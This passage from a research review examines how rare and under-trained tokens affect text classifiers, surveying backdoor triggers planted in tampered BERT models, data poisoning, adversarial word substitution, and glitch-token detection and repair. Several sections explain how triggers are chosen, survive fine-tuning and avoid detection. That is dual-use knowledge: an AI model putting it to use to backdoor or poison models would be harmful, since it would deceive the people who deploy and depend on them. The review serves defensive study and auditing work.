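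The flip rate also depends on how the classifier was trained. A higher learning rate and smaller batches raised the flip rate of Kurita and colleagues' clean toxicity classifier from 7.3% to 13.9%, while lowering its F1 by less than a point. A better measure would count only the texts whose label changed after the insertion.

The five strings were also not very rare. Kurita and colleagues chose them because each occurs fewer than 5,000 times in the Books corpus, part of BERT's training text. That corpus contains about 800 million words, so the limit is one occurrence in 160,000 words. A string near the limit would have appeared thousands of times in BERT's training text, while " TheNitrome" probably appeared almost never in GPT-2's. The experiment therefore provides evidence about uncommon strings but little about barely trained tokens.

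Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, come closer to a matched control. They inserted one of three words between a negative film review and the question about its sentiment. "Xylophone" did not occur in the fine-tuning data, while "Seriously" and "Honestly" are typical of reviews. The model, FLAN-T5-small, answers the question in words, and the table shows how often it answered "positive".

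| Inserted word | Before fine-tuning, test reviews | After fine-tuning, test reviews | After fine-tuning, training reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously | 14.0% | 6.6% | 0.12% |
| Honestly | 9.3% | 8.2% | 0.12% |
| Xylophone | 17.2% | 8.9% | 0.18% |

After fine-tuning, the unusual word did slightly worse than the other two on test reviews. The differences were roughly six and 21 reviews out of about 900 negative reviews in the test set. Before fine-tuning, the gap was larger, at 3 to 8 points.

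The last column is largely unaffected by errors the model would have made anyway, because the model made almost none on reviews it had trained on. Inserting "xylophone" changed the predicted label of at most 0.18% of these reviews. But a model is often very confident about its training examples, so these predictions are probably harder to change than others. "Xylophone" is also an ordinary English word that is merely absent from the labelled data.

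### Added punctuation and stop words

Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022), in *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms to Practical Input*, tested a different kind of insertion. They trained classifiers on cleaned text and tested them on raw text, which still contained the kinds of tokens that cleaning had removed from the training set. In one version, these were mainly punctuation marks and single characters, which made the texts 6% to 9% longer. A second version also included stop words such as "of" and "the". These are among the most common tokens in English, so the study is a useful control for experiments on rare tokens but does not test rare tokens itself.

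In the first version, convolutional networks and LSTMs both lost an average of 0.5 points of accuracy over four datasets. When stop words were also added, the convolutional networks lost an average of 3.3 points and the LSTMs lost 4.5. BERT's accuracy rose slightly on three of the datasets in both versions.

The exception was TREC-6, a set of short questions that classifiers sort by the type of answer required. BERT's score fell from 96.2% to 86.4% in the first version and from 85.6% to 55.2% with stop words. Neither drop is good evidence that meaningless tokens cause harm. Lists of stop words usually include "who", "where" and "when", which largely determine the correct category, and BERT had trained without them. The cleaning also removed capital letters, and this version of BERT distinguishes "Who" from "who", so the smaller drop could come from capitals rather than the added punctuation.

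One comparison in the study is directly relevant to poorly learned vectors. In some runs, the convolutional networks and LSTMs had a separate vector for each stop word, taken from fastText, a large set of pretrained word vectors. In others, the vocabulary lacked the stop words, so the classifier received the same "unknown" symbol for each one. Both sets of runs added the same words in the same positions, and the classifier had not trained on these words in either case. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, for runs in which the researchers kept the word vectors fixed during training.

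| Classifier | Dataset | Stop words with their own vectors | Stop words as the unknown symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Film reviews | +0.3 | −12.9 |
| Convolutional | Questions | −3.9 | −9.9 |
| Convolutional | Tweets | −1.8 | −1.9 |
| Convolutional | News | −1.2 | −10.5 |
| LSTM | Film reviews | −0.4 | −20.9 |
| LSTM | Questions | −9.4 | −27.3 |
| LSTM | Tweets | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| LSTM | News | −6.3 | −29.8 |

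On film reviews, the LSTM with unknown symbols was correct 51.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The same words did almost no damage when they had good vectors. This is fairly strong evidence that an inserted token's vector can matter much more than the insertion itself.

However, the proportion of unknown symbols was extreme, at about half of the test text in the film reviews, tweets and news articles. In training, the symbol had replaced the least frequent words, so the classifiers may have learned to treat it as a sign of rare content words. Accuracy on tweets also barely changed, so inserting a poorly learned token isn't always harmful, even in large amounts.

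### Small average effects and chosen tokens

The average effect of a few tokens reveals little about the most harmful token in a vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, and inserting one changes a text's score by an amount that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. A text with a score of 1.0 changes its label only if the score falls by more than 1.0, which is 3.3 standard deviations. A randomly chosen token does this about 0.04% of the time, so an experiment with random insertions would find almost no effect. But about 13 tokens would change the label, and a program that tried every token would find them.

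A sample of five strings can easily miss rare tokens that reliably flip labels. If 1% of rare tokens could do this, five chosen at random would include none of them 95% of the time.

Kuleshov and colleagues found the same gap between random edits and chosen replacements. Kurita and colleagues contrast their work with a 2019 study by Wallace and colleagues, who kept the model's weights fixed and searched for a trigger that worked on many texts.

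A successful search doesn't show that rarity is the cause. To test that, researchers would have to check whether under-trained tokens are more common among the tokens it finds than in the whole vocabulary. Kurita and colleagues measured the flip rate of every word in their vocabulary, but only in tampered models. For sentiment and toxicity, the planted triggers had much higher flip rates than other infrequent words.

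### Tampered classifiers

Kurita and colleagues studied the risk that someone publishes an altered version of BERT, which others then download and fine-tune on their own clean data. The table compares clean models with models altered by the study's most effective method.

| Task | Clean model | Tampering with knowledge of the user's data | Tampering with similar data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
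| Toxicity | 7.3% | 100% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Spam | 0.4% | 57.8% | 60.5% |

The tampering barely affected performance on texts without a trigger, except for spam in the last column, where F1 fell from 99.0 to 68.8. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is harder to disguise because most spam emails contain many strong signs that they are spam.

These rates are not evidence of where rare tokens are naturally located in embedding space, because tampering can turn almost any word into a trigger. Five company names, including Nvidia and Airbnb, also reached 100% as triggers.

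One comparison in the paper helps test the link between a token's vector and a classifier's label. The researchers changed only the vectors of the five strings, setting each to the average vector of words typical of the target class. After normal fine-tuning, the flip rate was between 30% and 39%, compared with 6.3% for an unaltered model under the same settings. Replacing a few rows of the embedding matrix is therefore enough to change many labels. But the researchers chose vectors that would favour one class, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to leave rare tokens in those positions.

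Rare tokens suit backdoor attacks because they seldom appear in the user's fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning leaves their altered embeddings almost unchanged. Fine-tuning would update a common word's embedding many times, and the word would also activate the backdoor in ordinary messages.

The trigger can still become less effective, because fine-tuning changes the layers that process the vector. One of Kurita and colleagues' methods, which didn't replace any vectors, had a 100% success rate on sentiment, but only 50.5% when users fine-tuned with a learning rate 2.5 times as high and smaller batches. Li, Song and colleagues doubled the learning rate again and measured 18.0% with the same method, not far above the 8.9% of their clean model. When they also tampered with the early layers, which fine-tuning changes less, the success rate was 56.5%.

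### Rare or medium-frequency triggers

Researchers disagree about whether rare words make the best triggers. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) tampered with 5% of the training texts for several sentiment classifiers and varied one word of the trigger phrase. The table shows how often the phrase caused a positive IMDb film review to be classified as negative.

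| Word in the trigger | Occurrences in the dataset | Doc2Vec and logistic regression | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 1,681 | 33% | 100% |
| powerful | 980 | 42% | 100% |
| capable | 433 | 91% | 100% |
| vigorous | 18 | 100% | 100% |

Doc2Vec is an older method that learns one vector for each document, so this pipeline is an embedding-based classifier. The Doc2Vec results support the case for rare words. BERT reached the maximum success rate with every word, so its results can't show a difference between words. The paper's success rates are nearly all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the test used only 33 reviews. If so, the results for "strong" and "powerful" would differ by only three reviews, but the jump to "capable" is too large to dismiss.

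All four words are ordinary English, so "rare" here means that they appear only a few times in the labelled data. It takes more altered examples to make a word a reliable sign of one class if the word already occurs in hundreds of reviews of both classes.

Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, also found that rare triggers require less tampering, since the share of training texts an attacker must alter rises almost linearly with the share that contain the trigger. They still consider words of medium frequency the best triggers, because a rare word that occurs almost only in one class is easy to spot. Some classifiers also replace rare words with an unknown symbol, which would remove the trigger. The disagreement over rare triggers is therefore mostly about whether the goal is to alter fewer texts or to avoid detection.

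Across the three trigger words Raghuram and colleagues tested, effectiveness neither rose nor fell consistently with rarity. After they added a trigger word to 5% of the positive training reviews, "Seriously" made the model misread 94% of negative reviews, "Xylophone" (which was absent from the original data) 85%, and "Honestly" 71%.

### Recent tests on frozen text embeddings

Most of the classifiers above learned their own vectors or fine-tuned the whole encoder. Many current systems instead train a small classifier on the output of a frozen encoder, and few studies have directly tested rare tokens in such systems. The closest test is by Chen and colleagues, whose sticky tokens harmed classification about as much as random tokens did in eight smaller encoders and more in three large ones. But they selected the tokens for their effect on similarity, not for rarity, and did not ask people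 whether the altered texts kept their meaning. They also tested only open encoders, and note that commercial ones from OpenAI and Google may behave differently.

Work from 2026 on frozen encoders has mostly examined disturbances other than rare tokens. *CDAE* covers synonyms, masked words and dropped words. *Towards Improved Sentence Representations using Token Graphs* (2026) describes a test where a classifier must interpret a short phrase containing a negation among random words, which make up 20% to 90% of the text. This is a good test of how well a pooling method handles noise, and it could also measure the effect of rarity if researchers compared random common words with random under-trained tokens.

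*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a small experiment with frozen BERT and 1,000 film reviews, 150 of them used for testing. The researchers added the same random shift to every token's embedding in a sentence. A rare token changes the input embedding at only one position, so its effect may be quite different. The researchers call the experiment a "qualitative sanity check".

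## Detecting unusual tokens and repairing their effects

Researchers have tested most repairs for unusual tokens on text generators, usually by asking a model to repeat or spell a token or count its characters. Only one of the main repairs, replacing rare words with common ones before classification, has reported results on text classifiers. Others change how the tokeniser splits a word, correct values inside the model or adjust the embeddings.

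### Replacing rare words in the input

The idea of replacing words as a remedy came from studying attacks in which a program swaps words for synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong label. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) ran four such programs against sentiment classifiers and counted how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the classifiers' training data. The replacements were consistently rarer. The table shows the average natural logarithms of the counts for RoBERTa on IMDb film reviews, which it classified with 93.4% accuracy before the attacks.

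| Attack | Replaced words | Substitutes | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random synonym | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Random word, most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% |
| Genetic search | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% |
| Words ranked by influence (PWWS) | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |

A gap of 2.5, as for PWWS, means that the old words were typically about 12 times as common as the new ones.

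Random synonyms differ most in frequency from the words they replace, but they did the least damage. Choosing the most damaging synonym instead of a random one more than halved the classifier's accuracy, yet the average frequency of the substitutes hardly changed. The frequency gap therefore mostly reflects that synonyms of common words are usually rarer, and it is poor evidence that rarity itself misleads the classifier.

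The gap can still help to detect attacks. Frequency-guided word substitution works in four steps:

1. Mark every word whose log frequency in the classifier's training data is below a threshold δ.
2. For each marked word, collect its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and its nearest neighbours among GloVe word vectors.
3. Replace the marked word with the most frequent of these candidates, provided that it is more frequent than the marked word.
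4. Run the classifier on both versions. If its confidence in the original label falls by more than a second threshold γ, treat the text as an attack.

In one example, RoBERTa classified "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the classification changed to negative with 56.3% confidence. Frequency-guided substitution restored both original words and reduced the confidence in "negative" to 0.1%, so the program would flag this text at any γ below 0.56.

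Mozes and colleagues set γ so that the method flagged at most 10% of unaltered texts in a validation set. On IMDb, it caught 76% of the successful PWWS attacks and 82% of those from the genetic search, with false alarms on 9.3% of unaltered reviews. On SST-2, a set of short texts from film reviews, it caught 66% of the successful PWWS attacks and 57% of those from the genetic search, with false alarms on 11.4% of unaltered texts. Classifying the repaired text instead of the attacked one raised accuracy on the PWWS reviews from 41.0% to 75.4%.

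These detection scores come from test sets with equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. If only one review in 100 were a PWWS attack, about 8% of the flagged reviews would be attacks at the same rates. Applying the substitutions to every text changed the accuracy of three classifiers by only −0.2 to +1.0 points on long reviews. On the short SST-2 texts, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 2.9 points.

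The method relies on attackers choosing rarer words, and human attackers do this less than automated ones. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analysed 170 IMDb reviews in which crowd workers had replaced words to mislead RoBERTa. On average, the log frequency of the substitutes was 0.6 lower than that of the original words, so the originals were typically about 1.8 times as common. For four automated attacks on the same reviews, the difference was between 1.5 and 2.5, so the originals were typically about 4.5 to 12 times as common.

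The human gaps also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If they followed a normal distribution, about 42% of the substitutes would be more common than the words they replaced, and a search for rare words could easily miss them. The detector would probably catch fewer human attacks, but the study did not test it on them. The gap also did not differ significantly between successful and failed attacks, which is further evidence that a rarer substitute isn't in itself more likely to fool a classifier.

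Frequency-guided substitution is also poorly suited to barely trained tokens. It counts whole words in the classifier's labelled data rather than tokens in the encoder's training text, and it needs a substitute with a similar meaning, which a string such as " TheNitrome" does not have. The classifiers in these tests were fine-tuned or trained from scratch, so the results may not apply to a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder.

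### Searching a vocabulary for glitch tokens

Repairing glitch tokens requires a list of them first. Testing the whole vocabulary gives the most complete list but is slow, taking an average of 27 hours per model in the experiments in *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). The paper's faster method tests whether the model can repeat each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary and records the model's internal values for each one. It then trains a simple classifier to recognise the values that go with failure, uses it to pick out suspected glitch tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, and runs the repetition test on those.

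GlitchProber took about an hour and a half per model and found 64% of the glitch tokens. Its precision was 100%, but only because its last step removes every suspect that passes the test. In the same comparison, GlitchHunter, which searches for dense groups of embeddings, found 27%, compared with 63% in its own paper. Detection rates evidently depend heavily on the models and the test.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token and calculate the entropy of its prediction:

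H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one token and 1.39 if it divides it equally between four. The program starts with one token, takes its 32 nearest neighbours in the embedding space and uses the gradient to estimate which eight would have the highest entropy. It tests those eight, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy and repeats the process. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it with three different prompts.

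Across ten models, the first 1,000 tokens the search selected included an average of 612 glitch tokens, and the next 1,000 added 368. The totals were about 10% higher than those of the best earlier method. One weakness is that the search is less likely to select a token if the model always answers with the same incorrect string, because the entropy is then low.

Both methods require a model that can answer a prompt. For an encoder that cannot generate text, the practical starting point is still the length or direction of the rows in its embedding matrix.

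### Splitting a glitch token into ordinary ones

Tang and colleagues tried to avoid glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B by deleting the merge rules that create them, so that the tokeniser leaves the text in smaller pieces. Both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before.

Deleting a glitch token's merge rule can break normal tokens that the tokeniser builds from it. In Qwen3.8, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokeniser needs it to build "Infrastructure". Without the merge, "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens, and the model fails the tests on it. Deleting the rules for all of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens repaired about 12,000 of them (41%) but broke about 14,200 normal tokens (6.5%).

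GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues' alternative, leaves the merge rules alone. The tokeniser runs as usual, and a program then replaces the ID of each known glitch token with the IDs of several ordinary tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" stays whole because its own ID is not on the list. The program chooses the replacement for each glitch token in advance:

1. It considers every sequence of normal tokens that spells the string exactly, including sequences that BPE would never produce.
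2. It ranks the sequences by how often the model fails on their individual tokens and on neighbouring pairs, with a small penalty for length, and keeps the best eight.
3. It puts each of these sequences into full prompts. A sequence has to pass three tests, after which 12 more prompts determine its utility.
4. It checks the sequence with the highest utility on four new prompts. If the model fails any of them, the original token stays.

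The utility of a sequence is

U = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed − 0.02 × added/8

Here "fixed" is the number of prompts on which the model fails with the original token but succeeds with the sequence, and "broken" is the number with the reverse result. "Passed" is the number on which the model succeeds with the original token, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. A sequence needs a utility above 0.05.

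Suppose the original token passes four of the 12 prompts, and a sequence with two extra tokens fixes six others. The sequence's utility is 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. If the sequence also fails one of the four prompts that the original passed, its utility drops by 0.5 to −0.005, so the program rejects it.

Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%. No normal token became a glitch token, because the program never changes a normal token's ID. A fixed rule that split each glitch token into the two pieces joined in its last merge repaired only 38% to 44% of them in three models, so choosing the sequence carefully matters.

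The final tests measure repetition, spelling and length, the same skills the program uses to choose the sequences, though with different prompts. Smaller pieces may also make spelling and counting easier whether or not the original token was under-trained. Easier spelling and counting can't explain the whole gain, since GlitchPatch fixed 82% of the tokens that fail at repetition.

Other tests suggest a real but smaller benefit. Average accuracy across five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8% on question answering about named things, sentence copying and code completion, all with glitch tokens in the input. The models' loss on the 32 tokens after a glitch token also fell slightly, by 3.8%. This last result is the most relevant to classifiers because it suggests that a glitch token also disturbs how a model processes the text around it.

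Building the replacement list took 0.4 to 2.1 hours on eight A100 processors, and operators have to rebuild it whenever the model or tokeniser changes. The average delay for users was below 0.1%. This method can't repair about 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens because no sequence of normal tokens spells them.

The method would need changes for a text encoder, which can't generate answers to the prompts used to select a replacement sequence. Splitting the glitch token into several tokens also gives the string more weight under mean pooling. In a text with 12 other tokens, one glitch token contributes 1/13 of the average, or about 8%, while three replacement tokens contribute 3/15, or 20%. The extra weight helps only if the replacement tokens' hidden states represent the string better than the glitch token's hidden state does.

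### Correcting activations, editing embeddings and adding adapters

GlitchProber also includes a repair that acts on the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer layer that process each position separately after attention has mixed information across positions. Zhang and colleagues found that the MLP values for glitch and normal tokens differed most in the later layers. This fits the idea that the abnormality persists through many layers. But the glitch tokens here are by definition those the model fails to repeat, so some of the difference may arise because the model is about to give a wrong answer.

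To set up the repair, the program runs a sample of normal tokens through the model. It looks for neurons (single values inside an MLP) that are active for more than 99% of these tokens and neurons that are active for none. When the input contains a glitch token, the program adds a constant to the values of the neurons that should be active and divides the values of those that should be inactive. In Llama-2-7B, it does this in layers 19 to 28 of 32.

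Across five models, this intervention repaired 50.06% of the glitch tokens, compared with 36.79% for a version that used the same constants in every model. In one test, it also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, from 45.3% to 41.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on repetition examples lowered the score to 22.9%.

GlitchCleaner, by Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, trains a correction instead of calculating one. It adds adapters, pairs of small matrices A and B, to the MLPs in the later layers. With the paper's settings, a weight matrix W becomes

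W′ = W + λAB

The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a token from the glitch list and 0 otherwise, so a prompt without glitch tokens goes through the original model. The adapters add less than 0.1% to the parameter count. They slowed generation by about 5%, from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second.

Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88% on five models. They trained the adapters on the glitch tokens, using the same prompt template as in detection, paired with the correct answers. The result is therefore mainly evidence that the adapters can learn these answers, and weaker evidence that they repair other uses of the same tokens. When Tang and colleagues ran GlitchCleaner on their ten models and three tasks, its repair rate was 70.73%.

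GlitchEdit, an earlier method by Tang and other researchers, mixes the token's row in the embedding matrix with the rows of one to ten normal neighbours and keeps the change if the model's behaviour improves. The table compares the four repairs in Tang and colleagues' tests. The practical tasks are the questions, copying and code completion mentioned above, where accuracy without repair was 45.2%.

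| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Accuracy on practical tasks | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | MLP values | 24.6% | 46.8% | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | 58.4% | 51.9% | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Adapters in the MLPs | 70.7% | 57.9% | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | Token IDs | 85.1% | 67.8% | Below 0.1% |

This comparison comes from the GlitchPatch paper, and GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner both did better in their own papers than they did here. An independent test would be more convincing. All the results concern text generators.

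Of the four, editing embedding rows would be the easiest to transfer to a frozen encoder, because it requires no extra program at run time. It would also avoid the side effect that edited rows have on predictions in text generators with tied embeddings. Kurita and colleagues changed many labels by replacing just five rows, so rows can matter to a classifier. But the nearest neighbours of a barely trained token may be unrelated to it in meaning, so mixing in their vectors could make the row look ordinary without making it correct.

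### Removing the mean and the leading directions

Another group of methods adjusts the whole embedding space instead of individual tokens. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 to subtract the mean from all word vectors and then remove the few directions in which the vectors vary most. They argued that these directions mainly encode word frequency, and removing them improved results on downstream tasks.

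Later evidence is mixed. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) cites studies in which reducing anisotropy helped with sentence comparison and multilingual benchmarks. It also cites work suggesting that higher anisotropy can help with clustering by meaning, and that reducing it doesn't consistently improve common language-understanding tasks. These benchmarks measure quality on ordinary text, so they don't show whether the adjustment would make a classifier less sensitive to unusual tokens.

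For a linear classifier, some of the answer follows from algebra. If μ is the mean text embedding, then

w·(z − μ) + b = w·z + (b − w·μ)

Subtracting the mean only changes the constant. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on w would learn the same weights and give the same scores, as long as z isn't rescaled to length 1 afterwards. An inserted token would still move z by the same amount. But subtracting the mean can affect classifiers that compare cosine similarities, because it changes the angles between vectors.

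Removing a direction from the embedding z can reduce how far an inserted token moves it. If c is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new embedding is z − (c·z)c. Suppose a token moves z by (0.3, −0.4) and c = (0, 1), so the second dimension is removed. The movement becomes (0.3, 0), and its length falls from 0.5 to 0.3. This could work well if barely trained tokens all move z in a direction that carries little meaning. But if complaints and other messages also differ in that direction, the classifier loses useful information.

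Changes to training can address the cause of the problem, but they require training a new model. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* uses syntactic smoothing, which gives rare tokens some of the learning signal that gradient gating can't supply. Whenever a token is the correct answer, tokens that occur as the same parts of speech receive a share of the training signal. The model can therefore learn from common verbs that a rare verb is a verb, but not what it means. In a small RoBERTa-style model trained on about 10 million tokens, the method improved results on infrequent tokens and reduced anisotropy.

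*Kronecker Embeddings* removes the input table. It calculates each token's vector from the bytes in its string and their positions, then applies one learned projection shared by all tokens, so no token has its own input row that could go untrained. In a test of small language models with 110 pairs of correct and misspelt prompts, the most likely next token was the same for both prompts in 55.5% of pairs, compared with 47.3% for a standard model, a difference of only nine pairs. The method also puts words with similar spellings but unrelated meanings, such as "compute" and "commute", close together.

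### Auditing an embedding-based classifier

The following procedure is inferred from the evidence on detection, insertion and repair, and is untested. It requires access to the encoder's weights and the classifier's scores.

1. List the suspect tokens. Remove those that ordinary text can't produce, then rank the rest by the length of their input vectors or, if training tied the embeddings, by their similarity to known untrained tokens. Note how often each one occurs in the classifier's labelled data, to help identify accidental correlations.
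2. Choose test texts that the classifier has not trained on. Include every class, a range of lengths and enough texts with scores near the threshold, where a small shift can change the label.
3. Insert each suspect at fixed positions, once and then several times. Tokenise the new text and check that the intended ID is really there, because the inserted string can merge or split differently next to other characters.
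4. Repeat the insertions with many different well-trained tokens as controls, including word fragments, in the same numbers and at the same positions.
5. Record the score before and after each insertion, with the direction of the change, and count label changes separately for each class.
6. Compare the suspects with the controls as groups. With 1,000 suspects, about ten should exceed the 99th percentile of the controls by chance, so 40 would be a warning sign and 12 would not. Test the most harmful suspects again on new texts, because the largest effects in any long list are partly luck.
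7. Ask people who don't know which texts are altered whether the worst insertions change the meaning or the correct label. Discard the cases in which they do.
8. If a problem remains, apply a repair and run the whole test again, including the unaltered texts. A repair that reduces the shifts but lowers accuracy on ordinary messages may not be worth using.
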